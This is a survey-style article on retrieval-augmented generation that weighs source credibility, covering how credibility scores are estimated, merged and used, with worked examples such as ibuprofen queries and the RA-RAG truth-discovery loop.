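# Retrieval-augmented generation that weighs the credibility of its sources

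## What retrieval-augmented generation is and why it needs credibility signals

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches documents for each question and gives both to a large language model, which writes the answer. Without the documents, the model relies on what it learned in training. That knowledge has gaps and stops at some date, and the model may make up a fluent answer to fill a gap. Retrieval lets it draw on a medical library, a company's manuals or this morning's news without being retrained. But the answers can then be no better than the documents behind them, and most RAG systems choose documents by how closely they match the question. Credibility-aware RAG also scores each document's trustworthiness and lets that score influence the answer.

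### From a question to an answer

The standard system has three components, which Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, set out as a database of documents, a retriever and a language model. Before any question arrives, the system cuts long documents into passages, and a small neural network turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. Passages about similar things get similar lists. When a question comes in, the same network makes an embedding of it, and the retriever compares the question q with every passage d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

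sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. The retriever keeps the passages with the highest values, often three to twenty of them. The system then places these passages and the question in the prompt, which is the text the model reads, and the model writes its answer.

Suppose somebody asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets. The search finds a health agency's page warning that the combination can raise blood pressure and strain the kidneys, a news story about a study of painkillers, and a forum post whose writer has taken both for years and says the combination is completely safe. In this invented example, the forum post might score 0.82 for similarity to the question, the news story 0.79 and the agency page 0.77. The forum post ranks first because its writer used the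 same everyday words as the person asking. Similarity measures what a passage is about, so a false statement about ibuprofen can score as high as a true one.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon point out in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that a clinical guideline and an AI-generated post on the same topic can have similar embeddings. They built a collection of 120 health documents and wrote ten of them to mislead while staying close to the test questions. Those ten made up 8% of the collection but took 32% of the top-five places when documents were ranked by similarity alone. The test had only ten questions, and the misleading documents were designed to be a hard case. The harm such passages can do is better established. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *CrAM* that a single false passage among several sound ones can sharply lower a model's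 accuracy.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of AI-written answers for a public website on the European Union run by Iceland's national university. Before the site's relaunch, five social-science students with a background in European affairs reviewed the answers and flagged any cited source they thought unfit. They flagged at least one source in 65 of the 187 answers that drew on open web search, or 35%. Of the 110 flags on web pages, 87 were for being untrustworthy and 23 for being irrelevant, so the search was mostly finding pages on the right topic. The problem was not apparent from the text of the answers, since those with a flagged source addressed the question and read well in Icelandic about as often as the rest, with no statistically significant difference. The reviewers objected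 to many pages because they were opinion pieces or came from partisan outlets, so the 35% is the share of answers that cited a distrusted source and is little guide to how many false statements reached the answers.

### Four faults that a passage can have

A passage may be irrelevant, like a page on giving ibuprofen to children with a fever, which does not help the person in the example. It may be outdated, like guidance that an agency has since revised. It may be mistaken, as when a reporter misreads a study. Or it may be deliberately false, as when a seller of herbal painkillers invents a danger. Following common practice, Einarsson and colleagues use "misinformation" for false or misleading content whatever the motive and reserve "disinformation" for deliberate deception.

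Each fault needs a different remedy. Better search filters out irrelevant documents, and checking publication dates catches much of the outdated guidance. Comparison with other sources can expose an honest mistake. Deliberate falsehoods are harder to counter, because their writers can study whatever signal the system relies on and imitate it.

Some of the literature nevertheless puts all of this into a single number. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, start from a relevance level R, where 3 is high and 1 is low. They lower it by one level for each full period that has passed between the passage's publication and the question, and a language model chooses the length of that period for each question, from one week to six months. Then they compare the result with a level S for the reliability of the source and keep the lower of the two:

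credibility = min( max(R − floor(age / period), 1), S )

A recent forum post that is exactly on topic (R = 3) but comes from a poor source (S = 1) gets a credibility score of 1. So does an agency page from an excellent source (S = 3) that concerns another drug (R = 1). Both go into the prompt marked "low", so the label doesn't show which one might contain false information.

Five of the seven datasets in the benchmark that Pan and colleagues assembled have labels based only on relevance. The labels in a sixth also reflect the age of news articles. Only the seventh, which has 480 news-quiz questions and fake articles written by language models, uses labels to mark falsehood. Their training data is also labeled only for relevance. A better score on the first five datasets therefore shows that a model has learned to ignore passages that don't help answer the question, which is useful, but it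 is weak evidence of how the model handles false passages.

Deng and colleagues use "credibility" more narrowly, to mean the probability that a document contains no misinformation. *ReliableRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in the same sense, but also computes a "reliability" score, which is a weighted sum of credibility and similarity to the question. This score has little to do with the reliability of a source, which is what most other work means by the term.

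### Passage, source and claim

A credibility score applies to one passage, while source reliability, as Hwang and colleagues define it, is the probability that the passage's publisher provides factual information. They checked 244 posts from an X account that shares breaking news and found 180 true and 64 false, a reliability of 0.74. A system that has only this figure must give every post from the account the same score, so it cannot tell the false posts from the true ones. The figure is still a reasonable starting point for scoring a passage when nothing else is known.

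Hwang and colleagues object to scoring passages by their publisher's reputation, since many sources have no clear reputation and a good reputation may not reflect a good record. Measured records have their own bias. They collected 388 fact-checked claims by one politician, of which 64 were true, giving a reliability of 0.165. But a fact-checking site had chosen those claims as worth checking, so the share of true statements in everything the politician says could be quite different.

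The claim is a smaller unit than the passage. One passage usually makes several claims, and a passage written to deceive can contain the right answer. Deng and colleagues produced their false passages by asking GPT-3.5 for a short news item supporting a wrong answer "rather than" the correct one. The results include statements such as that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein and not to Röntgen, which is false but names the actual winner. When Deng and colleagues replaced the correct answers inside these passages with "xxx", the accuracy of their own method fell in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.7 percentage points. Some of its earlier success had come from correct answers that the false passages mentioned in order to deny them.

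Jiang and colleagues break each document into claims, written as triples of subject, relation and object, and have a language model rate each one from 0 to 10. One example is the claim that in 1921 Albert Einstein became the first recipient of the Nobel Prize in Physics. Einstein and the prize are both real, but the relation between them is false. A single score for the whole document would average that error with the document's correct claims.

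### Where a score can act

Pan and colleagues give the formal definition that most later work follows. In ordinary RAG the model LM receives the question x and the retrieved passages d₁ to dₙ, and produces the answer y:

y = LM(x, d₁, …, dₙ)

In the credibility-aware version each passage arrives with its score c:

y = LM(x, (c₁, d₁), …, (cₙ, dₙ))

The score may be a word such as "high", a number from 0 to 10, or a probability. Read literally, the formula requires the score to be part of the model's input, which would exclude several methods that never show the model the score. Deng and colleagues define a method more broadly, as any way of combining a model, a question, the passages and their scores so that passages with different scores have different influence on the answer. This definition covers all five places where researchers have used the score.

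- It can change the ranking. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply similarity by a fixed value for the type of source: 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.40 for user-generated text. In the ibuprofen example this turns the order round, with 0.69 for the agency page, 0.59 for the news story and 0.33 for the forum post. A stricter system drops every passage below a threshold, which is exclusion.
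- It can weight a vote. Hwang and colleagues have the model answer once from each source separately and choose the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
- It can stand in the prompt as a label beside the passage, in the hope that the model takes notice.
- It can shape the model's own weights, the numbers that training sets. Pan and colleagues train a model further on examples with credibility labels so that it learns to use them.
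- It can act on the model's internal calculation while it writes. Deng and colleagues scale down attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word contributes to the next one, for words in low-scoring passages. Related methods intervene in decoding, the step at which the model picks its next word.

The first two and a label in the prompt don't change anything inside the model, so they work even when its owner offers it only as a paid service. Further training and changes to attention need access to the model's internals.

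### Exact match

Most experiments in this field use questions with short answers and report exact match (EM), the share of questions that the model answers correctly. Papers differ in what they count as correct. Under the strict rule, the model's whole output must match the reference answer, usually ignoring small differences in punctuation and capitalization, so "Wilhelm Röntgen" passes but "The first prize went to Wilhelm Röntgen in 1901" fails. Pan and colleagues use a looser rule, which requires only that the reference answer appear somewhere in the output. Hwang and colleagues use the same rule but call the result accuracy. The looser rule doesn't penalize wordy answers, but it also accepts some wrong ones, such as "not Wilhelm Röntgen but Albert Einstein".

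The choice of scoring rule can change a model's score greatly. Pan and colleagues report 50.9% for their 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. Jiang and colleagues tested the same model on the same dataset and report 5.8%, which they attribute to the long explanations it adds. They had also inserted a false document for each question, so the rule does not explain the whole gap, and the published figures are not enough to separate the two causes. Deng and colleagues had the same difficulty with Pan and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model, and switched to the looser rule when they compared their own method with it. EM figures can be compared safely within one paper's table, but seldom across papers.

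### Ideal and estimated scores

Deng and colleagues planted the false passages in their tests, so they know which ones are false. In half of the tests they use this knowledge to give the system ideal scores, with 10 for every passage retrieved from Wikipedia and 1 for every passage they had GPT-3.5 invent. In the other half they use estimated scores, which GPT-3.5 produces by reading each passage and rating it from 0 to 10 without being told where it came from. When one sound and one false passage are picked at random, the sound one gets the higher estimated score about 80% of the time, counting ties as half.

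Tests with ideal scores show only whether a method can use a perfect credibility signal. Nobody has such a signal in practice, and anyone who did could simply delete the passages marked 1. Deng and colleagues therefore leave exclusion out of their tests with ideal scores and compare against it only with estimated scores.

Jiang and colleagues ran the same methods both ways. The table gives each method's exact match (EM) on HotpotQA with Llama3-8B, a small open model, and one false document per question. Ordinary RAG, which uses no credibility scores, reached 19.3% in this setup.

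| Method | Ideal scores | Scores estimated by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Score written in the prompt | 48.4% | 38.5% |
| Exclusion | not tested | 38.6% |
| Attention scaling (CrAM) | 50.8% | 33.4% |
| ReliableRAG, variant TBS | 53.4% | 40.3% |
| ReliableRAG, variant SBS | 55.1% | 32.3% |

With estimated credibility scores, every method still beats ordinary RAG, but each does 10 to 23 points worse than with ideal scores. The ranking also changes, so results with ideal scores are a poor guide to choosing a method. The SBS variant drops from best to worst, and attention scaling goes from ahead of the simple prompt to 5 points behind it.

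Pan and colleagues report a similar comparison using what they call golden labels. On MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four steps of reasoning, replacing the retriever's labels with golden ones raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score from 34.0% to 62.6%. However, the golden labels mark passages that contain evidence for the answer as "high" and all others as "low". They give the model more information than even a perfect judge of honesty could, so the gain of nearly 29 points mostly measures how much it helps to know which passages matter.

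## Where credibility scores come from

Nobody can supply ideal scores outside an experiment, so a system has to estimate credibility from what it can observe. It can look up the publisher in a list of ratings, apply a rule to the date and type of source, or use a model to score the text. It can also compare sources, because accurate ones tend to agree.

### Rating lists

The company NewsGuard employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100 against nine criteria, and sells access to the results. Media Bias/Fact Check (MB/FC), a volunteer-run American website, gives each outlet a credibility level, a factuality rating from "low" to "very high" and a label for political bias. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of "perennial sources", whose reliability they have repeatedly debated, and sort them into categories such as "generally reliable" and "generally unreliable". People do the slow work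 of rating sources beforehand, so a RAG system only has to match a passage's web address against a list of ratings, which takes almost no time.

MB/FC's main limit is its coverage. Schlichtkrull (2024), in *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, reports that it covers almost 7,000 media organizations. Schlichtkrull then chose 20 questions about controversies and known falsehoods, and for each took two disagreeing pages from the first page of Google results. MB/FC had entries for 29 of these 40 sources, but nine of the entries were incomplete or lacked crucial information, which left half of the sources with no entry or an inadequate one.

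The ratings also reflect one organization's standards. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), a study of how models respond to news brands, describes MB/FC's ratings as contested and centered on the English-speaking world. Researchers still use such lists to test automated methods. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), for example, compares models' judgments with those of NewsGuard and MB/FC on 2,302 outlets. High agreement in such a test means that a model reproduces the raters' judgments, including any mistakes.

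### Rules based on metadata

A metadata rule assigns a passage a fixed value based on its date, publisher or author, without reading the text. In a simple case, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon assign fixed values to types of source, such as government or established news. Such a rule takes almost no computation and covers every passage with intact metadata, but it gives a health agency's guideline and a minister's press release the same value.

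Rules that score sources by date must set how quickly information becomes outdated. Pan and colleagues ask a language model to decide this three times and take the majority answer. The options they give it suit news, and the longest is six months. Even that option would give the lowest credibility level to an accurate passage from a five-year-old encyclopedia article about Röntgen.

Other rules score sources by prominence. PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's early search engine, gives a site a high value when other sites with high values link to it. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) uses PageRank to measure a website's authority. For people and works, it counts the language editions of Wikipedia that have a page on them, and it tests this on basketball players, films and songs. Both figures are objective and easy to collect, but they measure fame, so a widely linked tabloid can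 outrank a careful specialist journal.

### Classifiers trained on credibility signals

A credibility signal is a feature of the text that tends to go with low or high credibility, such as loaded language. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for journalists that runs five classifiers on a web page. The classifiers detect the story's angle, its genre (reporting, opinion or satire), 23 persuasion techniques, subjective sentences and machine-written text. Each returns a label and marks the sentences that led to it. The tool shows the results side by side and leaves the overall judgment to the journalist.

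Small classifiers need little computing power, but people first have to label thousands of training examples, and accuracy varies widely. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of real cases found. A perfect score is 1. Milner and colleagues report average scores across nine languages of 0.24 for persuasion techniques, 0.49 for genre and 0.60 for the angle of the story, with each category counting equally. The score for detecting subjectivity is higher, at 0.78 in English. All these signals concern style, so even perfect classifiers would not flag a false claim about ibuprofen written in the dry tone of a medical leaflet, and they might flag an angry column with accurate facts.

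Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, add a factual check and combine the signals into a rating for a whole website. They designed the method for new sites, which have no reputation to look up, and never give it the site's name. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, reads each article and judges whether it is propaganda, whether it is politically biased and whether its headline is misleading. It also compares the article with Google results and calls it factual, mixed or misleading. An article's weight depends on its age:

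weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

If a site has a factual article from 2026, another from 2025 and a misleading one from 2024, their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Misleading content then makes up 18% of the weighted total, compared with 33% in an unweighted count. A small decision tree turns such shares into a rating.

Eldifrawi and colleagues tested this on 300 websites and 25,141 articles. With the factual checks alone, the tree matched MB/FC's five-level factuality rating for 95% of sites, compared with 90% without weighting by date. One version also uses shares where the other uses raw counts, so the dates may not explain the whole gain. Rating a site takes a lot of work, because a site has 84 articles on average and each needs a web search and several model calls. A system would have to do this once per site and again whenever it updates the rating.

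### Asking a language model for a score

A language model can rate a source by its name, or a passage by its text. When it rates a source by name, it relies on what it learned about that source in training. Yang and Menczer asked nine models to rate sources this way in 2025, and Eldifrawi and colleagues summarize the results. The models' ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.50 with those of human experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between models was 0.79, so they shared many of their disagreements with the experts, and averaging several models' ratings would not remove those. Larger models tended to refuse to rate little-known sources, and smaller ones made more errors.

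Yao and colleagues compared several ways of asking a model to score websites for credibility, using five open models and 10,000 web domains. Rating ten sites one at a time takes ten calls, rating them as a list takes one, and their scheme for comparing them in pairs takes 35. For the largest model, Qwen3-32B, the scores' rank correlation with PageRank was between 0.74 and 0.75 whichever way they asked. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, it was 0.42 one site at a time, 0.67 with a list and 0.71 with pairs. Showing a weaker model several sites together evidently helps it rank them.

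Adding text from the website usually made the match with PageRank worse. With list scoring, Llama-3-8B's match fell from 0.66 to 0.27. Yao and colleagues conclude that authority is distinct from textual style. But PageRank depends only on links, so the text could help little in this test. The result doesn't show that reading a passage is useless for judging its truth.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) tests more directly whether credibility ratings track truth. It compares the ratings that three models gave to genuine information and to false claims that had circulated before fact-checkers examined them. All three rated the genuine information higher on average, by 2.09 points for Gemma-2-27B, 2.18 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.43 for GPT-4o-mini. The models can therefore tell the two groups apart to some degree, but a difference in averages doesn't show how often they misjudge individual passages. In Deng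 and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 ranked sound passages above false ones about 80% of the time, which is easier to interpret.

Credibility scores can be computed from a passage's text even when its source is unknown, but this usually requires an extra model call for each newly retrieved passage. *CrEst* (2025) avoids these separate calls by estimating the credibility of all documents in parallel, without human labels.

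### Written background checks

Schlichtkrull proposes that a model write a media background check, a short text on an outlet's ownership, funding, political leaning and record with fact-checkers. Unlike a number, this text can include the reasons a source is untrustworthy. The model first drafts the text from the outlet's name alone. The system then runs seven Google searches and keeps up to 30 results for each. A second model extracts answers from the pages, and the first model adds them to the text.

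Schlichtkrull compared the results with 1,000 reports by MB/FC's volunteers, using 42 templates for typical facts. GPT-3.5 recovered 22.7% of the facts from memory and 26.1% with search, and contradicted about 6% in both cases. The measure is noisy, since a human report scores only 84.1% when compared with itself, but most of the shortfall is real. Schlichtkrull read ten reports closely and found that the missing facts included editors' names, funding sources and failed fact-checks.

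Even incomplete background checks were useful to readers. Eleven researchers answered questions using two conflicting pages and rated how difficult it was to decide which page to trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the difficulty 1.95 with a background check and 2.88 without one. They also compared pairs of answers that GPT-4 had written from a single page. They preferred the answer written with a background check on the page's source in 165 of 220 comparisons, and the answer written without one in 26. These results show the preferences of a small group of specialists, not whether the answers were correct.

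Newer models still miss many facts. *MEDIAREF* (Nichols, Schlichtkrull and Ousidhoum, 2026) tested eight models on 200 outlets, using 21,921 web pages collected in advance to avoid repeated search fees. The collection included the pages that MB/FC's writers had cited. Even with much of the writers' evidence available, the models recovered only 25% to 30% of the facts. GPT-5-mini made the fewest errors but recovered no more of the facts than small open models did.

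Local newspapers fared worst, probably because few people write about them. Two of the researchers graded a sample of the checks from 0 to 3 for how much they helped a reader judge credibility, and the checks for 71% of the 34 local outlets scored 1 or less. For the *Jackson Sun*, one model wrote that there was no public record of failed fact-checks, which would also be true if nobody had ever checked the paper. Schlichtkrull also points out that a background check relies on web pages whose own reliability somebody would have to check in turn.

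### Source, document, sentence or claim

Scoring the source takes the least work, since one rating covers everything it publishes. But "source" can be ambiguous. Milner and colleagues' tool looks up individual social media accounts, so that a link to the BBC's account on X doesn't get the rating for X as a whole. A source may also be reliable on most topics but unreliable on one. Schlichtkrull gives the example of an outlet's coverage of a particular advertiser. A source's standards may also change, which is why Eldifrawi and colleagues give more weight to recent articles.

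Scoring each document separately can distinguish two articles from the same outlet, but each score still averages over everything in the article. Pan and colleagues therefore label single sentences as well as whole documents in their training data. But a sentence labeled on its own loses its context. "The combination is completely safe" can't be assessed without the names of the two drugs, and it shouldn't count against the author if the article goes on to refute it.

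Scoring single claims avoids the averaging, but it requires extracting the claims and finding evidence for each one. Milner and colleagues' tool searches a database of claims that fact-checkers have already debunked, which is quick but finds nothing on a new rumor. Claim scores also miss omissions, such as when a page makes only true statements about a painkiller but leaves out its effect on blood pressure.

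### The minimum rule

Most systems need one score per passage, so they have to merge their signals. Pan and colleagues start with a relevance level R, which they get by dividing the range of the retriever's scores into three equal intervals. They lower R by one each time the passage's age passes another full period of a set length (the threshold), then keep the lower of the result and the source level S, which they define separately for each application.

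If a highly relevant passage (R = 3) is seven weeks old and the threshold is one month, one full month has passed, so its relevance drops from 3 to 2. If the source has level 3, the lower of the two is 2, or "medium"; if it has level 1, the lower is 1, or "low". The table adds two cases with other thresholds.

| R | Age | Threshold | S | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | seven weeks | one month | 3 | 2 (medium) |
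| 3 | seven weeks | one month | 1 | 1 (low) |
| 3 | seven weeks | two weeks | 3 | 1 (low) |
| 3 | seven weeks | three months | 3 | 3 (high) |

The same passage from the same source can thus be low, medium or high, depending on which threshold the language model picks.

Taking the minimum means that a strength never makes up for a weakness, so an outdated passage scores low even if it is relevant and comes from an excellent source. This is a cautious choice when a single serious fault makes a passage unusable, but a single wrong signal is also enough to give a good passage a low score. If a system judged relevance, age and source each correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, only about 73% of the passages that deserve "high" would get it (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

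Using more than three levels may not help. When Pan and colleagues gave four ordinary models relevance-based scores from 0 to 9 instead of the three levels, the models did worse in 12 of 16 comparisons.

### Ranking by several criteria in ConflictRAG

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets strengths and weaknesses offset each other. Its four-step system scores passages for credibility only when they contradict one another on facts.

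1. It retrieves five passages and checks all ten pairs for contradictions. A small classifier handles 73% of pairs, and a language model takes those on which the classifier's confidence is below 0.7.
2. It sorts each contradiction into one of three types: factual, temporal (the passages describe different periods) or a difference of opinion.
3. It resolves the contradiction. For a temporal conflict it prefers the newest passage, and for a difference of opinion it presents all the views. For a factual conflict it ranks the passages by credibility.
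4. It writes an answer that names its sources and points out the conflict.

For the ranking, a language model rates each passage from 0 to 1 on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other passages. The weight of each criterion depends on how much the passages differ on it. With m passages, and pᵢⱼ as passage i's share of the total score on criterion j, the system calculates

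Eⱼ = −(1 / ln m) Σᵢ pᵢⱼ ln pᵢⱼ  and  wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ) / Σₖ (1 − Eₖ)

E is the entropy, which equals 1 when all passages score the same, so a criterion that doesn't distinguish them gets no weight. Suppose the agency page on ibuprofen scores 0.9 for authority and 0.6 for recency, and the forum post scores 0.3 and 0.8. If these were the only criteria, authority would get a weight of 0.93 and recency 0.07. The system then defines a hypothetical passage with the best score on every criterion and another with the worst, and measures each real passage's distance from the best (D⁺) and from the worst (D⁻). The passage with the highest value of D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻) ranks first, which here is the agency page.

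Unlike the minimum rule, this method can favor a passage with one serious weakness if it does well elsewhere. Its scores are also relative, so some passage always comes first even when all five are poor, while the minimum rule can mark all five "low". The weights also reward differences between passages whether or not those differences are related to truth.

Wang and colleagues compared the ranking with human judgments on 200 factual conflicts. The ranking picked the right source in 82.7% of cases, compared with 78.3% for simply asking the language model to choose, 71.2% for equal weights and 53.4% for a random choice. Its advantage over asking the model is about nine cases out of 200.

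The system's contradiction detector reached an F1 of 88.7% on 500 questions to which GPT-4o had added conflicts. That score measures how well it detects disagreement, not how well it identifies the false passage. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions with naturally occurring disagreements, the F1 was 83.4%.

ConflictRAG also answered more questions correctly than the strongest competing method, which gave the same model, GPT-4o-mini, one detailed prompt to find and resolve conflicts. It led by 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points on all three test sets, with 65.8% correct against 60.5% on AmbigQA, for example. GPT-4o graded the answers and may have scored ConflictRAG's higher for their notes about conflicts. Wang and colleagues estimate a gain of 3.1 to 3.7 points on the cautious assumption that only ConflictRAG benefited from this. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from credibility ranking.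 Removing the whole third step lowered the score on the constructed questions by 13.2 points, but that step also handles temporal conflicts and differences of opinion.

### Sources without a rating

Few papers specify what a RAG system should do with a source that has no rating. Milner and colleagues' tool shows a warning only for sites on its lists of unreliable sources, so a site without a warning may be reliable or may never have been examined. Einarsson and colleagues gave their model a list of trusted domains to prefer but allowed it to cite others.

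The minimum rule makes the choice explicit because even unknown sources need a value for S. Setting S to 3 for them means ignoring the source. Setting it to 1 marks every new or obscure publisher "low", however good the passage, and setting it to 2 prevents any of their passages from being rated "high". With any of these defaults, a local newspaper that nobody has rated gets the same source level as a fraudulent site registered last week. Telling them apart requires evidence from what they have published, which Eldifrawi and colleagues' method uses, but the new site may have published very little.

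## Estimating source reliability from agreement between sources

A system can compare an unrated website with other sites that cover the same matters. If its statements usually agree with theirs, it is probably fairly accurate, and more so if the other sites are accurate themselves. But the system doesn't know how accurate those sites are either, so it has to estimate the reliability of all the sites and the truth of their claims together. It rates a site as more reliable if its claims are likely to be true, and a claim as more likely to be true if reliable sites make it. Computer scientists call this truth discovery.

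Sources are judged by their claims and claims by their sources, so the calculation has to start from a guess. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual procedure, which gives all sources the same weight and takes a vote on each claim. It then raises the weight of sources that often agreed with the winning answers, votes again, and repeats until nothing changes, without a human having to check any claim. The reasoning is that a question such as who won the first Nobel Prize in Physics has one right answer and many wrong ones, so sources that independently agree are probably right.

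### From crowd workers to websites

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (Li and Yu, 2014) traces the idea of estimating reliability from agreement to Dawid and Skene (1979), who wanted to combine labels from several people of unknown skill. Their model gives each person a table with the probability of each answer for each true label. For example, a table can show that someone recognizes dogs but labels half the sheep as dogs. An algorithm alternates between estimating the true labels and estimating the tables.

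Li and Yu also analyze a simpler model, in which each person has a single accuracy w and spreads any errors evenly over the other L − 1 labels. If all labels are equally common, the best weight for that person's vote is

weight = ln( (L − 1)w / (1 − w) )

A voter who guesses at random is right 1/L of the time and gets a weight of 0. With two labels, an accuracy of 0.9 gives a weight of 2.2 and an accuracy of 0.6 gives only 0.4, so it takes six weaker voters to outvote the stronger one. In practice, the accuracy w has to be estimated, and the logarithm magnifies errors in estimates near 0 or 1. Li and Yu therefore use the simpler weight Lw − 1, which is also 0 for random guessing.

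TruthFinder, by Yin and colleagues (2008), applied truth discovery to conflicting information from websites. According to Li and colleagues, it introduced the idea that one claim can support another. If one record gives a patient's height as 175 cm, a second record of 176 cm makes the first more credible, and a record of 185 cm makes it less credible. A system that counted only identical answers would treat all three heights as conflicting.

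In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the approach to 2.8 billion facts that 16 programs had extracted from more than two billion web pages. Each fact has the form (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Their model assumes that a source with accuracy A states the true value with probability A, and each of n possible false values with probability (1 − A)/n. A source that states a value therefore multiplies that value's odds against any rival by nA / (1 − A). This is the expression inside Li and Yu's logarithm, with n in place of L − 1. The model then updates each source's accuracy to the average probability of the values it states, and repeats the calculation.

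The extraction programs made far more errors than the websites did. In one example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it, but five programs report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times because some of them misread the pages. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the reliability of both the programs and the pages, so that a page isn't judged less reliable because a program misread it. A RAG system has a similar problem because its language model can misread an accurate passage.

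They obtained scores for 119 million pages, less than 6% of the total, because most pages yielded fewer than five usable facts. To check the results, they examined 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Twelve of the others mostly stated trivial facts, for example that the films on a Hindi film site are in Hindi. Only 20 of the 85 trustworthy sites had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. Agreement on facts can thus identify accurate sites that few others link to.

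The starting estimate of each source's accuracy also matters. Dong and colleagues replaced a uniform estimate of 0.8 with values based on Freebase, a large database of facts. A measure of how well the model separates true facts from false ones, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.44 to 0.69. Freebase also supplied many of the test labels, so this may overstate the gain. There is still good reason to expect some gain, because with equal starting weights the first round follows the majority. The majority is a poor guide in a fact-extraction task that Li and colleagues cite, where only one or two of the 18 systems produced 62% of the true answers.

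### The estimation loop in RA-RAG

Hwang and colleagues adapt Li and Yu's method to RAG in a system called RA-RAG (reliability-aware RAG). Before the system is used, they turn statements in the sources' documents into checking questions. For example, the statement that 5G networks cause COVID-19 becomes the question "What causes COVID-19?" A language model answers each question once per source, using only that source's passages, and abstains if they don't contain an answer. A second model groups answers that mean the same thing. The loop then runs as follows, where N is the number of sources.

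1. Give every source the weight v = 1.
2. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer. The answer with the largest total wins.
3. Calculate each source's reliability w, which is the number of its answers that match the winners divided by the number of questions on which it did not abstain.
4. Set each source's weight to v = Nw − 1 and return to step 2. Stop when the weights no longer change or after a set number of rounds.

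Suppose three sources answer four questions, each with the possible answers x and y.

| Source | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | x | x |
| B | x | x | y | abstains |
| C | y | x | x | y |

In the first round, x wins the first three questions. Question 4 ends in a tie, which the formula doesn't resolve, so this example leaves it out for now. A matches the winner on all three questions, and B and C each match on two. The weights become 3 × 1 − 1 = 2 for A and 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1 for B and for C.

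In the second round, A's larger weight breaks the tie on question 4 in favor of x. C now matches on only two of four questions, so its reliability and weight both fall to 0.5. B's reliability stays at 2/3, because abstaining doesn't count against it. The weights are now 2, 1 and 0.5, and another round changes nothing.

Since abstentions don't count, a source that answered only question 2 would have a reliability of 1.0, the same as A. A loop like this needs many answers from each source to estimate reliability well. Hwang and colleagues use 200 checking questions and simulated sources that answer 60% of them, or 120. For a source whose true reliability is 0.8, the estimate is typically off by about 0.04 with 120 answers and 0.18 with only five. A new website with only a few articles is therefore nearly as hard to score this way as with a rating list.

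Li and Yu's rule multiplies by L, the number of possible answers. Hwang and colleagues use N instead because open questions have no fixed list of answers, and N sources can give at most N different ones. For yes/no questions this factor is too large. The example has only two possible answers, so C's record of one match in two is no better than chance. Its final weight would be 0 with L = 2, but it is 0.5 with N = 3. With 1,000 sources, one that is right 10% of the time would get a weight of 99 and one that is right 90% of the time a weight of 899, so ten bad sources could outvote a good one. That is defensible if there are hundreds of possible wrong answers, since bad sources would then seldom agree by chance. Hwang and colleagues note that the factor can be limited when there are many sources.

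The loop can also settle on the wrong solution. Li and colleagues illustrate truth discovery with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians. Source 2 is right about all six.

| Source | Washington | Lincoln | Gandhi | Kennedy | Obama | Roosevelt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Virginia | Illinois | Delhi | Texas | Kenya | Georgia |
| 2 | Virginia | Kentucky | Porbandar | Massachusetts | Hawaii | New York |
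| 3 | Maryland | Kentucky | Mumbai | Massachusetts | Kenya | New York |

Majority voting gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace. The example is meant to show that truth discovery can recover the right answer, Hawaii, although only one source gives it. Whether RA-RAG's loop recovers Hawaii depends on how it breaks the three-way tie on Gandhi's birthplace. If it picks Porbandar in the first round, the weights of the three sources become 0, 1.5 and 1, Hawaii beats Kenya by 1.5 to 1, and the loop ends with full trust in source 2. If it picks Mumbai, the weights of sources 2 and 3 are swapped, and the loop ends with full trust in source 3. It then keeps Kenya for Obama and also changes Washington's birthplace to Maryland. Li and Yu warn that their method can get stuck in this way.

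A further risk is that the language model answers from memory when a source has nothing relevant, and the answer is credited to the source. Hwang and colleagues gave Llama3-8B irrelevant passages for questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and told it to use only the passages. It still answered 26% of the questions correctly. They added a filter that replaces answers the passages don't support with an abstention, which cut the figure to 4%. In a test with one good source and four bad ones that rarely had relevant passages, the loop without the filter gave the bad sources too much weight. Accuracy was 49.0% without the filter and 53.7% with it, close to the 54.1% that the system reached with the true reliabilities.

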